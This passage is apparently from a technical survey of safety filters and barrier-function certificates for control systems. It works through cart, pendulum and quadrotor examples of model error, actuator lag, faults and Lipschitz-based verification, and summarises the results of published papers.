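A verifier would still certify h = x for this model. Treating the model's error as a disturbance does not help by itself, because the error, 0.5u², depends on the command the filter outputs.

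If the engineer knows the curve and can limit commands to u ≤ 1, a simple fix is to have the filter choose the push w = u − 0.5u² as if w were the input. Software then converts w to the command u = 1 − √(1 − 2w). Many plants have no convenient inverse like this, so researchers have developed more general remedies.

### Making the command a state

Ames and colleagues restore the form by treating the command as part of the state and letting the filter choose how fast it changes:

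dx/dt = F(x, u), du/dt = v.

The new input v enters linearly, however complicated F is. A barrier function on the larger state (x, u) is called an integral CBF. In the full version, a nominal controller sets the rate at which u changes, and the filter adds a correction v to that rate only when needed.

This moves the input further from h. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears. In the example, dh/dt = u − 0.5u² contains the old input u, so the relative degree is one. Once u is a state, the new input v appears only in the second derivative, so the relative degree is two. The filter therefore works with a new function, h_e = dh/dt + γh. For the example,

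h_e = u − 0.5u² + γx, and dh_e/dt = (1 − u)v + γ(u − 0.5u²).

Keeping h_e nonnegative enforces the original CBF inequality. The coefficient of v is positive below u = 1 and negative above it, so the filter raises a command that is too low and lowers one that is too high. The affine model got this correction wrong. At u = 1 the filter cannot influence h_e, but h_e is rising at 0.5γ anyway. The definition of an integral CBF requires such a check wherever the coefficient of v is zero.

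The construction has several costs:

- The starting command has to be safe as well as the starting state. At x = 0 with u = 3, h_e is −1.5, so the theorem does not apply even though x is in the safe set.
- The theorem puts no limit on v, whereas real actuators take time to change their output.
- With limits on u as well, the quadratic program may have no solution. Ames and colleagues assume that it has one and leave the conditions for this to future work.
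- The filter needs F and its derivatives. A filter that still believed dx/dt = u would make the same mistake as before.

Their simulation used a cruise-control model that is already affine, so it did not test the method on non-affine plants, which need it most. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Integral Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) extends the idea to systems with a high relative degree, again for general F(x, u).

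### Bounding the error of an affine fit

Another remedy keeps an affine model and adds a margin for its error. This works best over a small range of commands. For |u| ≤ 1, the line u − 0.25 is within 0.25 of the plant's true rate, u − 0.5u². Subtracting the margin gives a worst-case rate of u − 0.5, so the filter requires u ≥ 0.5 at the boundary. The plant then moves away from danger at a rate of at least 0.375.

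Tripling the range of commands to |u| ≤ 3 multiplies the error by nine. The best line is now u − 2.25, with an error of up to 2.25. The worst case is therefore u − 4.5, so the filter requires a command of at least 4.5. No command within the limit satisfies this, even though u = 1 would be safe.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to affine neural networks without assuming that the true dynamics are affine. They define a trusted region of states and commands close to the training data, and bound the model's error there by

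ε = L·b + e.

Here e is the largest error on the training data in the region, b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, which they estimate from samples. Their planner keeps the system inside the region. In their tests on a quadrotor and a robot arm, a planner that used the same learned model but ignored the error bound could become unsafe.

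The tracking controller needs at least as many inputs as states. A robot arm under velocity control meets this condition, but the cart, with two states and one input, does not. Knuth and colleagues note that their error bound also works for learned models that are not affine, but that designing a controller for them is much harder.

More recent work also learns the affine part. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state. They fit it as f̃(x) + g̃(x)u, using random sine and cosine functions of the state, which reduces training to a regression with an exact solution. They then subtract a margin from the safety constraint, using a statistical method called adaptive conformal prediction to set the margin from the errors observed so far.

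If the plant is not affine, this margin has to cover whatever the model cannot represent. In the example, if the model is dx/dt = u and past commands never exceeded 1, the largest error on record is 0.5, but a command of 3 produces an error of 4.5. The method updates its margin as it runs, but only after it measures the larger error. Zhou and colleagues tested it in simulation on a cart-pole and a quadrotor. They list both as control-affine, so the tests do not show what happens when the form is wrong.

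In *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2026) fix a controller and approximate the resulting motion with a different affine function of the state in each of many small cells, with an error set for each cell. A linear program finds a barrier function by checking the corners of the cells and of the error sets. A verifier then tests the barrier function on the original nonlinear model. If the test fails, they enlarge the error set where it failed and solve again. This removes the risk of trusting a bad approximation of the original model, but they still assume that the model itself is known and control-affine.

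### Certificates for general dynamics

One can also define a certificate without the affine form. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) considers a system whose next state is f(x, u), with no restriction on f. The certificate is a function B that is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. At every state x where B(x) ≤ 0, some command u must also make B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0. If such a B exists, some controller keeps the system safe.

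B is hard to find because the search has to handle every state and a suitable command for each. Murali and colleagues extend this idea to more complicated tasks, such as visiting a region infinitely often. They search for their certificates with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. Dawson and colleagues warn that such methods work only for polynomial systems and scale poorly to many dimensions.

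The problem is easier if the controller is fixed. Substituting u = k(x) removes the command from the inequality, so the verifier has only one motion to check at each state. It no longer matters how u entered the dynamics. However, the proof covers only that controller, and retraining it means repeating the check.

Verifiers can also handle nonlinear expressions directly by enclosing them between linear upper and lower bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this for neural CBFs, including the control inputs. The method applies to a wide class of dynamics and to much larger networks than SMT-based tools can handle.

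Squires and colleagues keep a filter but no longer require it to find the closest safe command. They prove that, for their aircraft, holding the speed, levelling the wings and raising the nose always satisfies the barrier condition. When the learned controller proposes something unsafe, the simplest version of the filter switches to this manoeuvre. Another version tests commands along the line between the proposed command and the safe one. A third uses a network trained to suggest closer alternatives, with the line search as a fallback.

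None of the three versions had a safety violation in simulation, and all performed about as well as the best standard learning methods, which had no safety guarantee. Even the simplest version was competitive, so finding the closest safe command made little difference on these tasks. The proof takes the most work, because someone has to find a safe manoeuvre for each new plant and show that it always works. For the self-driving car, the proof also assumes that the cars ahead never turn or leave their lanes.

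## What happens when the actuators differ from the model?

A plant can have exactly the form f(x) + g(x)u and still respond to commands differently from its model. The CBF inequality,

sup over admissible u of [ ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ] ≥ −α(h(x)),

contains four separate assumptions about motors and brakes:

- Input limits. The "sup" covers every command that the proof treats as admissible. If the hardware cannot deliver the best of them, the inequality may hold on paper and fail in the plant.
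- Input matrix. The factor g(x) converts a command into a rate of change. An error in g gives the filter's correction the wrong strength or the wrong direction.
- Speed of response. The same u stands for the command that leaves the filter and for the force that acts on the plant at that moment, so the proof allows no time for the force to build up.
- Absence of faults. Neither g nor the limits depend on time, so the proof does not cover a brake that weakens halfway through a run.

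### Weak brakes and late brakes

Suppose full braking in the model slows the cart at 1 metre per second squared, and the cart is 2 metres from the wall, moving toward it at 2 metres per second. Its stopping distance is 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres, so h = 0 and full braking stops it exactly at the wall. The table shows what happens under full braking if the real brakes differ from those in the model.

| Real brakes | Speed at the wall |
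|---|---|
| 1 m/s², at once | 0 |
| 0.8 m/s², at once | 0.89 m/s |
| 1 m/s², after a delay of 0.1 s | 0.63 m/s |
| Rising gradually to 1 m/s², with a time constant of 0.1 s | 0.62 m/s |

In the second row, the square of the speed falls from 4 to 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. A 20% shortfall in braking therefore leaves the cart with 20% of its initial kinetic energy and 45% of its initial speed. In the third row, the cart covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 1.8 metres to stop in.

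A safety filter that starts braking earlier makes this crash less severe but does not prevent it. With α(h) = h and a learned controller that lets the cart coast toward the wall at 2 metres per second, the filter starts braking 4 metres from the wall. If the brakes deliver only 80% of each command, the cart still hits the wall at about 0.33 metres per second. Near the end the filter commands full braking, which would hold h constant in the model, but h keeps falling in the plant because the brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

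With brakes that decelerate it at 0.8 metres per second squared, the cart needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it is moving at that speed between 2 and 2.5 metres from the wall, no command can prevent a crash, but the h computed from the model is still positive.

The right repair depends on how the brakes fall short. If they deliver 80% of every command, software can multiply moderate commands by 1.25. If they follow commands accurately up to 0.8 but cannot brake harder than that, rescaling does not help, and the designer has to recompute h for the weaker brakes. Recomputing it moves the edge of the safe set from 2 metres to 2.5 metres at this speed.

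### Limits that are correct but unchecked

An input limit can cause crashes even when its value in the model is correct. In Kim's simulations, the robot with inertia could always accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. The simulations therefore test what happens when a designer builds a filter without checking that the accelerations it requires are within the limit, rather than what happens when an actuator weakens.

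Kim compares this robot with "passively safe" systems, which stay in the safe set if the command is zero. Examples are a robot that sets its velocity directly and a three-joint arm under velocity control. Neither had a collision in 100 trials at any setting, and their filters always had a solution.

For the robot with inertia, the results of the high-order CBFs depended on both the gain and the top speed. The table shows part of Kim's results, giving first the percentage of trials with a collision and then the percentage in which the filter had no solution.

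| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 30 / 5 |
| 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 4 | 60 / 8 |
| 5 | 50 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 74 / 7 |

Collisions were far more common than unsolvable filter programs. At the worst setting, 82% of trials ended in a collision, but only 2% had an unsolvable program. An engineer who watched only for unsolvable programs would have missed most of the collisions.

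In the cart example, a high gain combined with a high speed can require more braking than the actuators can produce. With h = p and both gains equal to γ, the high-order constraint is u ≥ 2γ|v| − γ²p. The method keeps p at or above |v|/γ, and at that minimum distance the required braking is γ|v|. A gain of 2 at 5 metres per second can require 10 metres per second squared, twice what Kim's robot could produce.

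Yet Kim's robot had no collisions in 100 trials at that gain and top speed. The robot moved in two dimensions among round obstacles, so the cart's formula does not prove that the setting was invalid, but it does illustrate Kim's warning that zero collisions cannot validate a setting. Meeting the formula's requirement does not guarantee safety either. A gain of 4 at 1 metre per second requires an acceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, and Kim's robot still crashed in 17% of trials at that setting.

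Kim also warns against leaving actuator limits out of the analysis. Without them, the inequality is mathematically easier to satisfy, but the resulting controller may command forces that no motor can produce.

### Why an error in g is harder to handle than an error in f

Let f̂ and ĝ be the model's versions of f and g, and let f̃ and g̃ be the errors, so that f = f̂ + f̃ and g = ĝ + g̃. The rate of change of h is then

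∇h·f̂ + ∇h·ĝu + ∇h·f̃ + ∇h·g̃u.

The term with f̃ doesn't depend on the filter's command, so a fixed margin can cover it. The term with g̃ grows with the command, so if the filter issues a larger command to compensate for the error, the error grows too.

Suppose that at the boundary the drift lowers h at a rate of 1, and the model predicts that each unit of command raises it by 1. If the model is perfect, u = 1 is enough to keep h from falling. If the drift could lower h at a rate as high as 1 + e, the filter needs u ≥ 1 + e. If instead each unit of command could raise h by as little as 1 − e, the filter needs u ≥ 1/(1 − e).

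| Possible error e | Command needed if the error is in f | Command needed if the error is in g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | No command works |

If the hardware limits the command to 3, the filter can tolerate an error of up to 2 in the drift but only up to 2/3 in the input's effect.

Assuming a weak actuator is not always safe either. Suppose a drain removes 1 litre per second from a tank and, in the model, a pump adds u litres per second. At the minimum level, a filter that uses this model requires u ≥ 1. If the command is u = 1 and the pump delivers only 80% of it, the level drops below the minimum. At the maximum level, the filter allows u up to 1. If the command is again u = 1 but the pump delivers 120% of it, the tank overflows. The designer needs a range for the actuator gain g that covers both errors.

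Such errors arise in ordinary use. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a robot's g changes when it picks up a load. In *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*, Nguyen and Sreenath (2020) simulated a two-legged robot walking with an unknown load, using a filter that guards against the worst error within set bounds. They also ran preliminary tests on a physical cart with springs. They pointed out that several learning-based methods of the time put all the uncertainty in f and assumed that g was known exactly.

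Some later methods still assume that g is known. For example, in *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Sweatland, Patil and Dixon (2024) train a neural network to estimate f while the system runs, with no training beforehand, which removes the need for a large dataset. If the assumed g is wrong, the error goes into the estimate of f.

Suppose the cart's brakes deliver 80% of each command, but the estimator treats them as delivering 100%. Under a steady command of 0.5, the cart slows at 0.4, and the estimator fits the missing 0.1 as drift toward the wall. If the filter then commands 1, the corrected model predicts a deceleration of 0.9, but the brakes deliver only 0.8. The network can adapt again, but only after the cart has braked less than predicted.

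### When no command passes the robust test

*Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) treats f and g as uncertain together. Its method records states, commands and the resulting rates of change. Each record rules out some combinations of f̃ and g̃, more at nearby states than at distant ones. The filter then searches for a command that satisfies the inequality for every remaining combination.

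One record cannot separate an actuator error from an error in the rest of the model. If the cart slows at 0.8 under a command of 1, it could have weak brakes on a level track or perfect brakes on a slight downhill slope. A second record with a different command can separate the two. Taylor and colleagues prove that, for m inputs, m + 1 suitably different commands are enough to keep the set of possible errors bounded everywhere, though the set can still be very large far from the data.

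They also prove that the filter has no solution exactly when the data leave open a model in which the input has no effect on h and the drift alone breaks the inequality. The true plant cannot behave this way, because the method assumes that h is a valid CBF for it. But the filter has to satisfy the inequality for every model the data allow, and no command can do that in such a model. The last row of the table above is an example, since the input's effect could be anything from 0 to 2.

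Lederer and colleagues assume that the input's effect never falls below a positive minimum, which directly excludes such models. Taylor and colleagues also place no limits on the command. Real limits can leave the filter without a usable command sooner, as in the example with a limit of 3.

The simulation used an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to keep near upright. The model had the wrong mass and length, and it omitted a loss of motor effect that was greatest when the pendulum was upright. Together, these errors reduced the effect of torque in that position to less than a fifth of what the model predicted. A filter that relied on the model let the pendulum leave the safe set, while the data-driven filter kept it inside. The data-driven filter worked about as well with data on two different commands at each recorded state as with data on six.

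The result supports the theoretical claim that a few well-chosen commands are enough. However, the data had no noise, and Taylor and colleagues calculated the required Lipschitz constants from the pendulum's true equations, which a user with a real plant would not have.

When the filter has no solution, one response is to collect more data while the system is running. Capone, Cosner and colleagues take this approach in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) and develop it in a 2025 paper. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error range to each prediction. For each possible command, it gives a lowest and a highest plausible rate of change of h. The filter normally requires the lowest value to satisfy the inequality. If no command qualifies, the system applies the command with the best highest value,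 measures the result and updates the model. If that command doesn't raise h as hoped, the measurement corrects the estimate that led the system to choose it.

The 2025 paper proves that if the system takes measurements often enough, then with high probability the filter regains a solution before the system leaves the safe set. The proof requires a valid CBF with some margin, a known limit on how fast the state can change, and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. This norm measures a function's size and roughness relative to the kernel, the formula that sets how closely the model relates values at different points.

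According to the 2023 paper, the designer can obtain the margin by enlarging the safe set slightly if the inequality also holds in a region outside the set. This is reasonable where small violations are harmless, but it does not work for the cart, which cannot recover once it is inside its stopping distance.

Capone and colleagues simulated a car with cruise control and a quadrotor, without giving the algorithm information about how commands affected either one. In the runs they show, the car's filter often had no solution during the first 6 seconds, and the quadrotor's during the first 2, but both stayed safe. These runs took measurements 100,000 times per second. In batches of 100 runs with less frequent measurements, some failed, but fewer than with random exploratory commands.

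Real actuators would respond too slowly for that measurement rate. A brake with a time constant of 0.1 seconds completes only 0.01% of its response in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The algorithm would measure almost no effect from its command and could estimate that the brakes barely work. The simulations therefore show that the method can learn an unknown g when the actuators respond instantly, but not that it can do so when they lag.

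### Lag and delay

The error from an actuator's lag depends on the commands that the filter has already sent, so a designer cannot simply treat it as an outside disturbance of limited size. For such disturbances, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that the system generally stays in an enlarged set rather than the original one, and notes that the command plus the error may exceed the input limits.

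In *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021) simulated a point mass that had to pass a round obstacle. When the actuators matched the model, a high-order CBF filter kept the mass out of the forbidden area. With an added delay of 0.13 seconds, the mass slightly entered that area despite the same filter, and the commands oscillated while the filter was active. Longer delays caused larger violations, and a gradual lag caused similar problems.

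To cover such effects, the force on the plant can be written as u + w, where u is the force the filter commanded and w is the difference between the force the actuator delivers and u. For a delay of τ seconds, w(t) = u(t − τ) − u(t). This difference is small when the command changes slowly, but it can be twice as large as u when the command reverses quickly.

The designer passes the command through a known mathematical filter F to produce a signal z. F must be strong enough at each frequency that

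∫₀ᵀ e^(γt)(‖z‖² − ‖w‖²) dt ≥ 0 for every time T,

where γ is the constant in α(h) = γh. This limits the total size of w over time, with later moments counting more, but does not limit w at any one instant. The designer does not need to know the exact delay, only a range that contains it.

The safety filter then guards against the worst possible w. After some algebra, its constraint becomes

∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ‖∇h·g‖²/(4λ) − λ‖z‖² ≥ −γh,

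where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The two subtracted terms are margins. When the constraint holds at every moment, the integral condition ensures that h(T) ≥ h(0)e^(−γT), the same bound as in the ordinary proof.

The margin λ‖z‖² grows with the square of the command, while the command's benefit grows only linearly. So, as with an error in g, a stronger correction can add more to the required margin than it contributes to meeting the constraint. Seiler and colleagues note that the program may have no solution even without input limits. If the bound allowed w to be as large as u at every frequency, the actuator could cancel any command, and the constraint would have a solution only where the system was already safe with no command. A smaller λ tends to make a solution easier to find but leads to wider detours around the obstacle.

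In their simulation, the new filter took a wider path, stayed clear of the obstacle and oscillated less. The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- f and g are exactly right, apart from the actuator's lag.
- The delay stays within the assumed range. In the simulation, the true delay was 0.13 seconds and so was the top of the range, so the test did not go beyond what the filter was built for.
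- F bounds the error for every delay in that range. Seiler and colleagues fitted it to ten sample values.
- The filter can measure the plant's state, and its program has a solution at every moment.

If the delay is known, a designer can use a less cautious method and apply the filter to a prediction of the state at the time when the command will take effect. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, when the cart is 2.2 metres from the wall, the filter would act as if it were 2 metres away, and so would command full braking 0.2 metres earlier. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines such a prediction with the method of treating the command as part of the state. The paper derives a formula for checking whether the state and input constraints can be satisfied at the same time, and adds a margin for errors in the prediction, such as those from an uncertain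 delay. It demonstrates the method on a cruise-control example.

Hardware tests include whatever lag the real actuators have. In the F-16 flights by Singletary and colleagues, any mismatch with the model was small enough for the filter to work in all fourteen scenarios. These flights alone do not show how much more mismatch the filter could have tolerated.

### Faults

A fault changes g or the input limits during operation. Suppose the cart is 3 metres from the wall, moving toward it at 2 metres per second, when its maximum braking deceleration drops from 1 to 0.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance rises from 2 metres to 4, so it will hit the wall at 1 metre per second even if the filter detects the fault immediately and brakes as hard as it can.

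To guarantee safety through this fault, the filter has to keep the cart in the smaller safe set for brakes of 0.5 from the start. The designer must decide in advance which faults to cover, and that protection keeps the cart further from the wall on every run, whether or not a fault occurs.

Learning can help if the fault leaves the plant far enough from the boundary of the safe set and with enough control. Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu (2021), in *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers*, developed an algorithm for plants with unknown f and g, partly to handle sudden failures. It uses only data from the current run to calculate intervals that must contain the entries of f and g, and it narrows them as more data arrive. The controller uses the resulting estimate of g and intervenes only near the boundary of the safe set. An extension covers some cases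 in which the plant loses control in the direction that matters for safety.

They also show that the controller needs no data if g is a square, positive definite matrix, which roughly means that each push moves the plant partly in the direction of the push. Knowing the direction is enough because the controller can keep pushing harder until the plant responds. But they place no limit on the command. The failed brakes in the cart example still push in the right direction, and the cart crashes because they cannot push hard enough.

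A fault in the middle of a run can also invalidate the algorithm's intervals, because it combines the intervals from all its measurements and so relies on f and g staying the same since the first one. The system would have to detect the fault and discard the data from before it. Even with fresh data, the intervals depend on known upper bounds on how fast f and g change from one state to another.

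## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a finite check into a proof?

The upper bounds that Verginis and colleagues need for their intervals are Lipschitz constants. These constants also let engineers prove properties of states they never checked. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts certificates for unknown plants by how they deal with unchecked states. Some methods draw random samples and give a probabilistic guarantee, some rely on Lipschitz constants, and some use another structural property of the plant.

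### The covering argument

Let q(x) be the amount by which a certificate's condition holds at state x, so that the proof needs q(x) ≥ 0 throughout some region. Suppose that q has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y in the region.

Now choose finitely many check points so that every state in the region lies within a distance ε of at least one of them. If q is at least Lε at every check point, it is nonnegative everywhere. To prove this, take any state x and let y be its nearest check point. Then

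q(x) ≥ q(y) − L‖x − y‖ ≥ Lε − Lε = 0.

With a margin of 0.1 at the check points and L = 5, the largest usable ε is 0.02. Suppose the region is a unit cube and distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). Each check point then covers a small cube with sides of 0.04, so 25 points per axis are enough. The check needs 625 points in two dimensions, about 244 million in six, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for a robot with twelve state variables. At a billion checks per second, the robot's check would take almost two years.

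If the true constant is 10, the value between check points could fall to 0.1 − 10 × 0.02 = −0.1. A function that zigzags between 0.1 at the check points and −0.1 halfway between them would pass every check. Its results would be the same as those of a function that equals 0.1 everywhere, so the engineer couldn't tell from them that the proof is invalid.

### The network's constant and the plant's constant

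The function q combines the certificate, the controller and the plant, so its Lipschitz constant depends on all three. Suppose the plant moves in steps, with next state f(x, u), and the controller is u = k(x). Let B be a certificate that is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. If B never rises from one step to the next, the system cannot reach an unsafe state. The condition to check is therefore

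B(f(x, k(x))) − B(x) ≤ 0.

Take two states a distance d apart. The controller's commands at these states differ by at most L_k·d. The next states differ by at most (L_x + L_u·L_k)d, where L_x and L_u bound how strongly the plant's next state responds to the current state and to the command. The values of B at the next states then differ by at most L_B times that distance, and the values of B at the current states by at most L_B·d. Adding these gives a constant for the whole condition:

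L = L_B(L_x + L_u·L_k + 1).

L_B and L_k are Lipschitz constants of neural networks, so anyone who has the weights can compute upper bounds on them. A simple method is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. This gives a valid bound for common activation functions such as the ReLU, max(0, s), whose slope never exceeds 1. The bound can be loose, however. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its true constant is 1, but the product of its two spectral norms is 2.

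L_x and L_u are properties of the plant, so they cannot be computed from network weights. However many measurements are taken, the plant's response could still change more sharply between two measured states. A valid upper bound therefore requires further knowledge, such as the equations of motion with limits on their parameters. Some methods instead estimate the constants from data, including the one in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025).

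The argument also works in continuous time. *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2022) uses it to check CBF conditions on a finite grid. The CBF inequality contains the gradient of h, so the designer also needs a bound on how fast that gradient changes. If h is a ReLU network, its gradient generally jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no such bound exists. Discrete-time conditions avoid this problem because they compare the certificate's values, not its gradient.

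### A validity condition for unknown plants

Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, build the covering argument into training. They train a controller and a certificate B together, using recorded one-step motions of the plant. At the sampled states, training has to find a number η that satisfies three conditions:

- B ≤ η on the starting states;
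- −B plus a small positive constant ≤ η on the unsafe states;
- B(next state) − B(state) ≤ η on all sampled states.

A negative η means that all three conditions hold with a margin of −η. If every state lies within ε of a sample, the certificate is valid when

L_max·ε + η ≤ 0,

where L_max is the largest Lipschitz constant of the three conditions. The training loss penalises any violation of this inequality, and another term keeps the networks' constants below chosen limits. If training succeeds, no separate verification is necessary. If it fails, the method draws no conclusion about safety.

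They tested on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity. They treated its equations as unknown but assumed L_x = 1.1 and L_u = 0.01. Training took 15 minutes on average and reached η = −0.0007637 with ε = 0.00016. A square grid that fine over the pendulum's range of states would have about 48 million points.

The paper gives L_max as 4.2, but its formula and constants give 2(1.1 + 0.01 × 22 + 1) = 4.64. The validity condition still holds, since 4.64 × 0.00016 is about 0.00074, just under the margin of 0.00076. However, the proof would fail if the true L_x exceeded about 1.17, only 6% more than the assumed value.

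The assumed bound of 1.1 is valid here, because the pendulum's equations give an L_x of about 1.055. An engineer with a real pendulum and no equations could not make this comparison, and a margin of 6% would leave little room for a wrong guess.

Anand and Zamani also point out that B(next state) − B(state) cannot have a margin at an equilibrium point, because the next state equals the current one and the difference is exactly zero. They suggest leaving a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the training data. This is harmless if B is far enough below zero there, because a state close to the equilibrium cannot move far enough in one step to make B positive, but it does require a separate check.

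### Piecewise-affine barrier functions

Strong and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by choosing a certificate with a simpler shape. In two dimensions, their method connects the sampled states into triangles and searches for a function W that is linear on each triangle. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but setting the values of W directly at the corners makes exact constraints easier to enforce. The safe set consists of the states where W ≤ 0.

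At each corner x of a triangle, with recorded next state x⁺, the method requires

W(x⁺) − γW(x) + b·L·c < 0.

Here γ is a nonnegative number chosen for the triangle, b is an upper bound on the slope of W, L is the plant's Lipschitz constant, and c is the length of the triangle's longest side. For plants with a command input, c also accounts for differences between the commands at the corners.

The term b·L·c covers the states inside the triangle. Because W is linear over the triangle, its value at an interior state is the weighted average of its values at the corners. Only the next state is uncertain, and it can differ from the same weighted average of the recorded next states by at most L·c, which changes W by at most b·L·c. This margin depends on the size of each triangle, so the method needs closely spaced data only where the condition is hard to satisfy.

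Strong and colleagues tested three systems, all with two state variables:

| System | Assumed L | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 0.5837 | 441 states |
| Nonlinear, no input | 4.05 | 10,201 states |
| Linear, one input | 0.5837 for the state, 1 for the input | 441 states with 21 inputs each |

For the nonlinear system, the method found a larger safe set than a standard approach that used the equations and a quadratic Lyapunov function. For the linear system with an input, the safe set was nearly the largest possible. The assumed constants are valid here too. The nonlinear system's equations give about 4.03, just below the 4.05 assumed in the proof.

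The margin also restricts which sets the method can certify. At a corner on the boundary of the safe set, W(x) = 0, so W(x⁺) must be below −b·L·c. Since W changes by at most b per unit of distance, the next state must be more than L·c inside the boundary. On the nonlinear system's grid, L·c is about 0.115, and the region is 2 units wide. Doubling the assumed L would double this distance. Halving the grid spacing would restore the original distance but require about four times as many samples.

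Strong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot certify a set if some boundary state moves to another boundary state. The cart's largest safe set is an example. Full braking from the exact stopping distance moves the cart along the boundary curve, so no amount of data would give the required margin.

Standard methods for dividing the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, also become difficult to use beyond six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite a recent method that handles up to 17.

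### When the plant differs from its model

A Lipschitz constant can also extend a proof about a model to plants that behave slightly differently from it. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train a function V that must fall by at least a margin m at every step until the system reaches its goal. V is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, so a system whose V keeps falling reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state.

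Suppose the plant's next state differs from the model's prediction by at most δ. The value of V can then differ by at most L_V·δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. V still falls by at least

m − L_V·δ

at every step, so the guarantee survives if δ is less than m/L_V.

This argument uses only the Lipschitz constant of V, which a designer can compute and limit during training. It does not need the plant's constant, because the verifier has the model's equations and can check the condition throughout the region. The proof instead assumes a disturbance bound δ on how far the plant can deviate from the model in one step.

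The tests used a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables and a simulated spacecraft docking task with four. Wang and colleagues compared standard training with training that capped L_V, and with adversarial training, which searches for the worst perturbations of the next state. They then used a verifier to find the largest δ for which the conditions held. These are the averages over five runs:

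| Training method | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0042 | 0.0086 |
| Capped L_V | 0.0072 | 0.0163 |
| Adversarial | 0.0081 | 0.0124 |

Capping L_V raised the certified δ by a factor of 1.7 for the pendulum and 1.9 for docking. The improvement of up to 4.6 times reported in the abstract comes from a single pendulum comparison in which standard training did unusually badly (0.0015, against 0.0084 with the cap).

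The verified values are larger than m/L_V because a global Lipschitz constant allows for the steepest slope of V anywhere, while the verifier checks V only around each predicted next state. For docking, m was 0.01 and the cap was 1, so the formula guarantees a δ of at most 0.01.

In simulation, random perturbations of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any training method, so testing with random noise alone would not have distinguished the controllers. With perturbations of size 0.03 chosen to raise V as much as possible, the standard controller in the docking task succeeded from 41% of starting states, and the controller with the capped certificate succeeded from all of them.

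The certified bounds are small in physical terms. In the pendulum's equations, a command u changes the angular velocity by 8u in one step. With u = 0.05, a motor that delivers 2% too little torque shifts the next state by 0.008, which is more than the average bound of 0.0072. Wang and colleagues list handling errors in the dynamics, the observations and the controller's output as future work. Their theorem already covers a change in the dynamics if its effect on the next state stays below δ at every state the system reaches.

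### Choosing the constant

An engineer who is unsure of L can choose a high value to be safe, but this makes certification harder. In the unit-cube example, assuming L = 10 when the true value is 5 halves the allowed ε, which raises the number of check points from 625 to 2,500 in two dimensions and from 244 million to 15.6 billion in six. If the data are already fixed at ε = 0.02, the required margin rises to 0.2, so a valid certificate with a margin of 0.1 fails.

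Designers can lower a network's Lipschitz constant, but setting it too low can hinder training. Wang and colleagues found that capping L_V at 1 for the docking task gave a larger certified δ than capping it at 2 or 3. With a cap of 0.8, training did not finish within 12 hours. A certificate has to rise between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a function with a very low slope may not rise enough over that distance.

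Another way to reduce the number of samples is to space them farther apart where there is more slack. A state deep inside the safe set can move some way toward the boundary without leaving the set, so the samples around it can be sparser. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, derive the allowed spacing ε for each level of the barrier function. In one setting of their two-dimensional example, ε is about 0.004 at the edge of the set and about 0.11 halfway to its deepest level. Varying the spacing cut the number of samples from 2.06 million to about 112,000, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

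Mulagaleti and Del Prete's formula requires upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function and of the plant under its controller. For the plant's constant, however, they suggest sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest observed rate of change. As they note, this gives a lower bound, so on its own it does not meet the theorem's condition.

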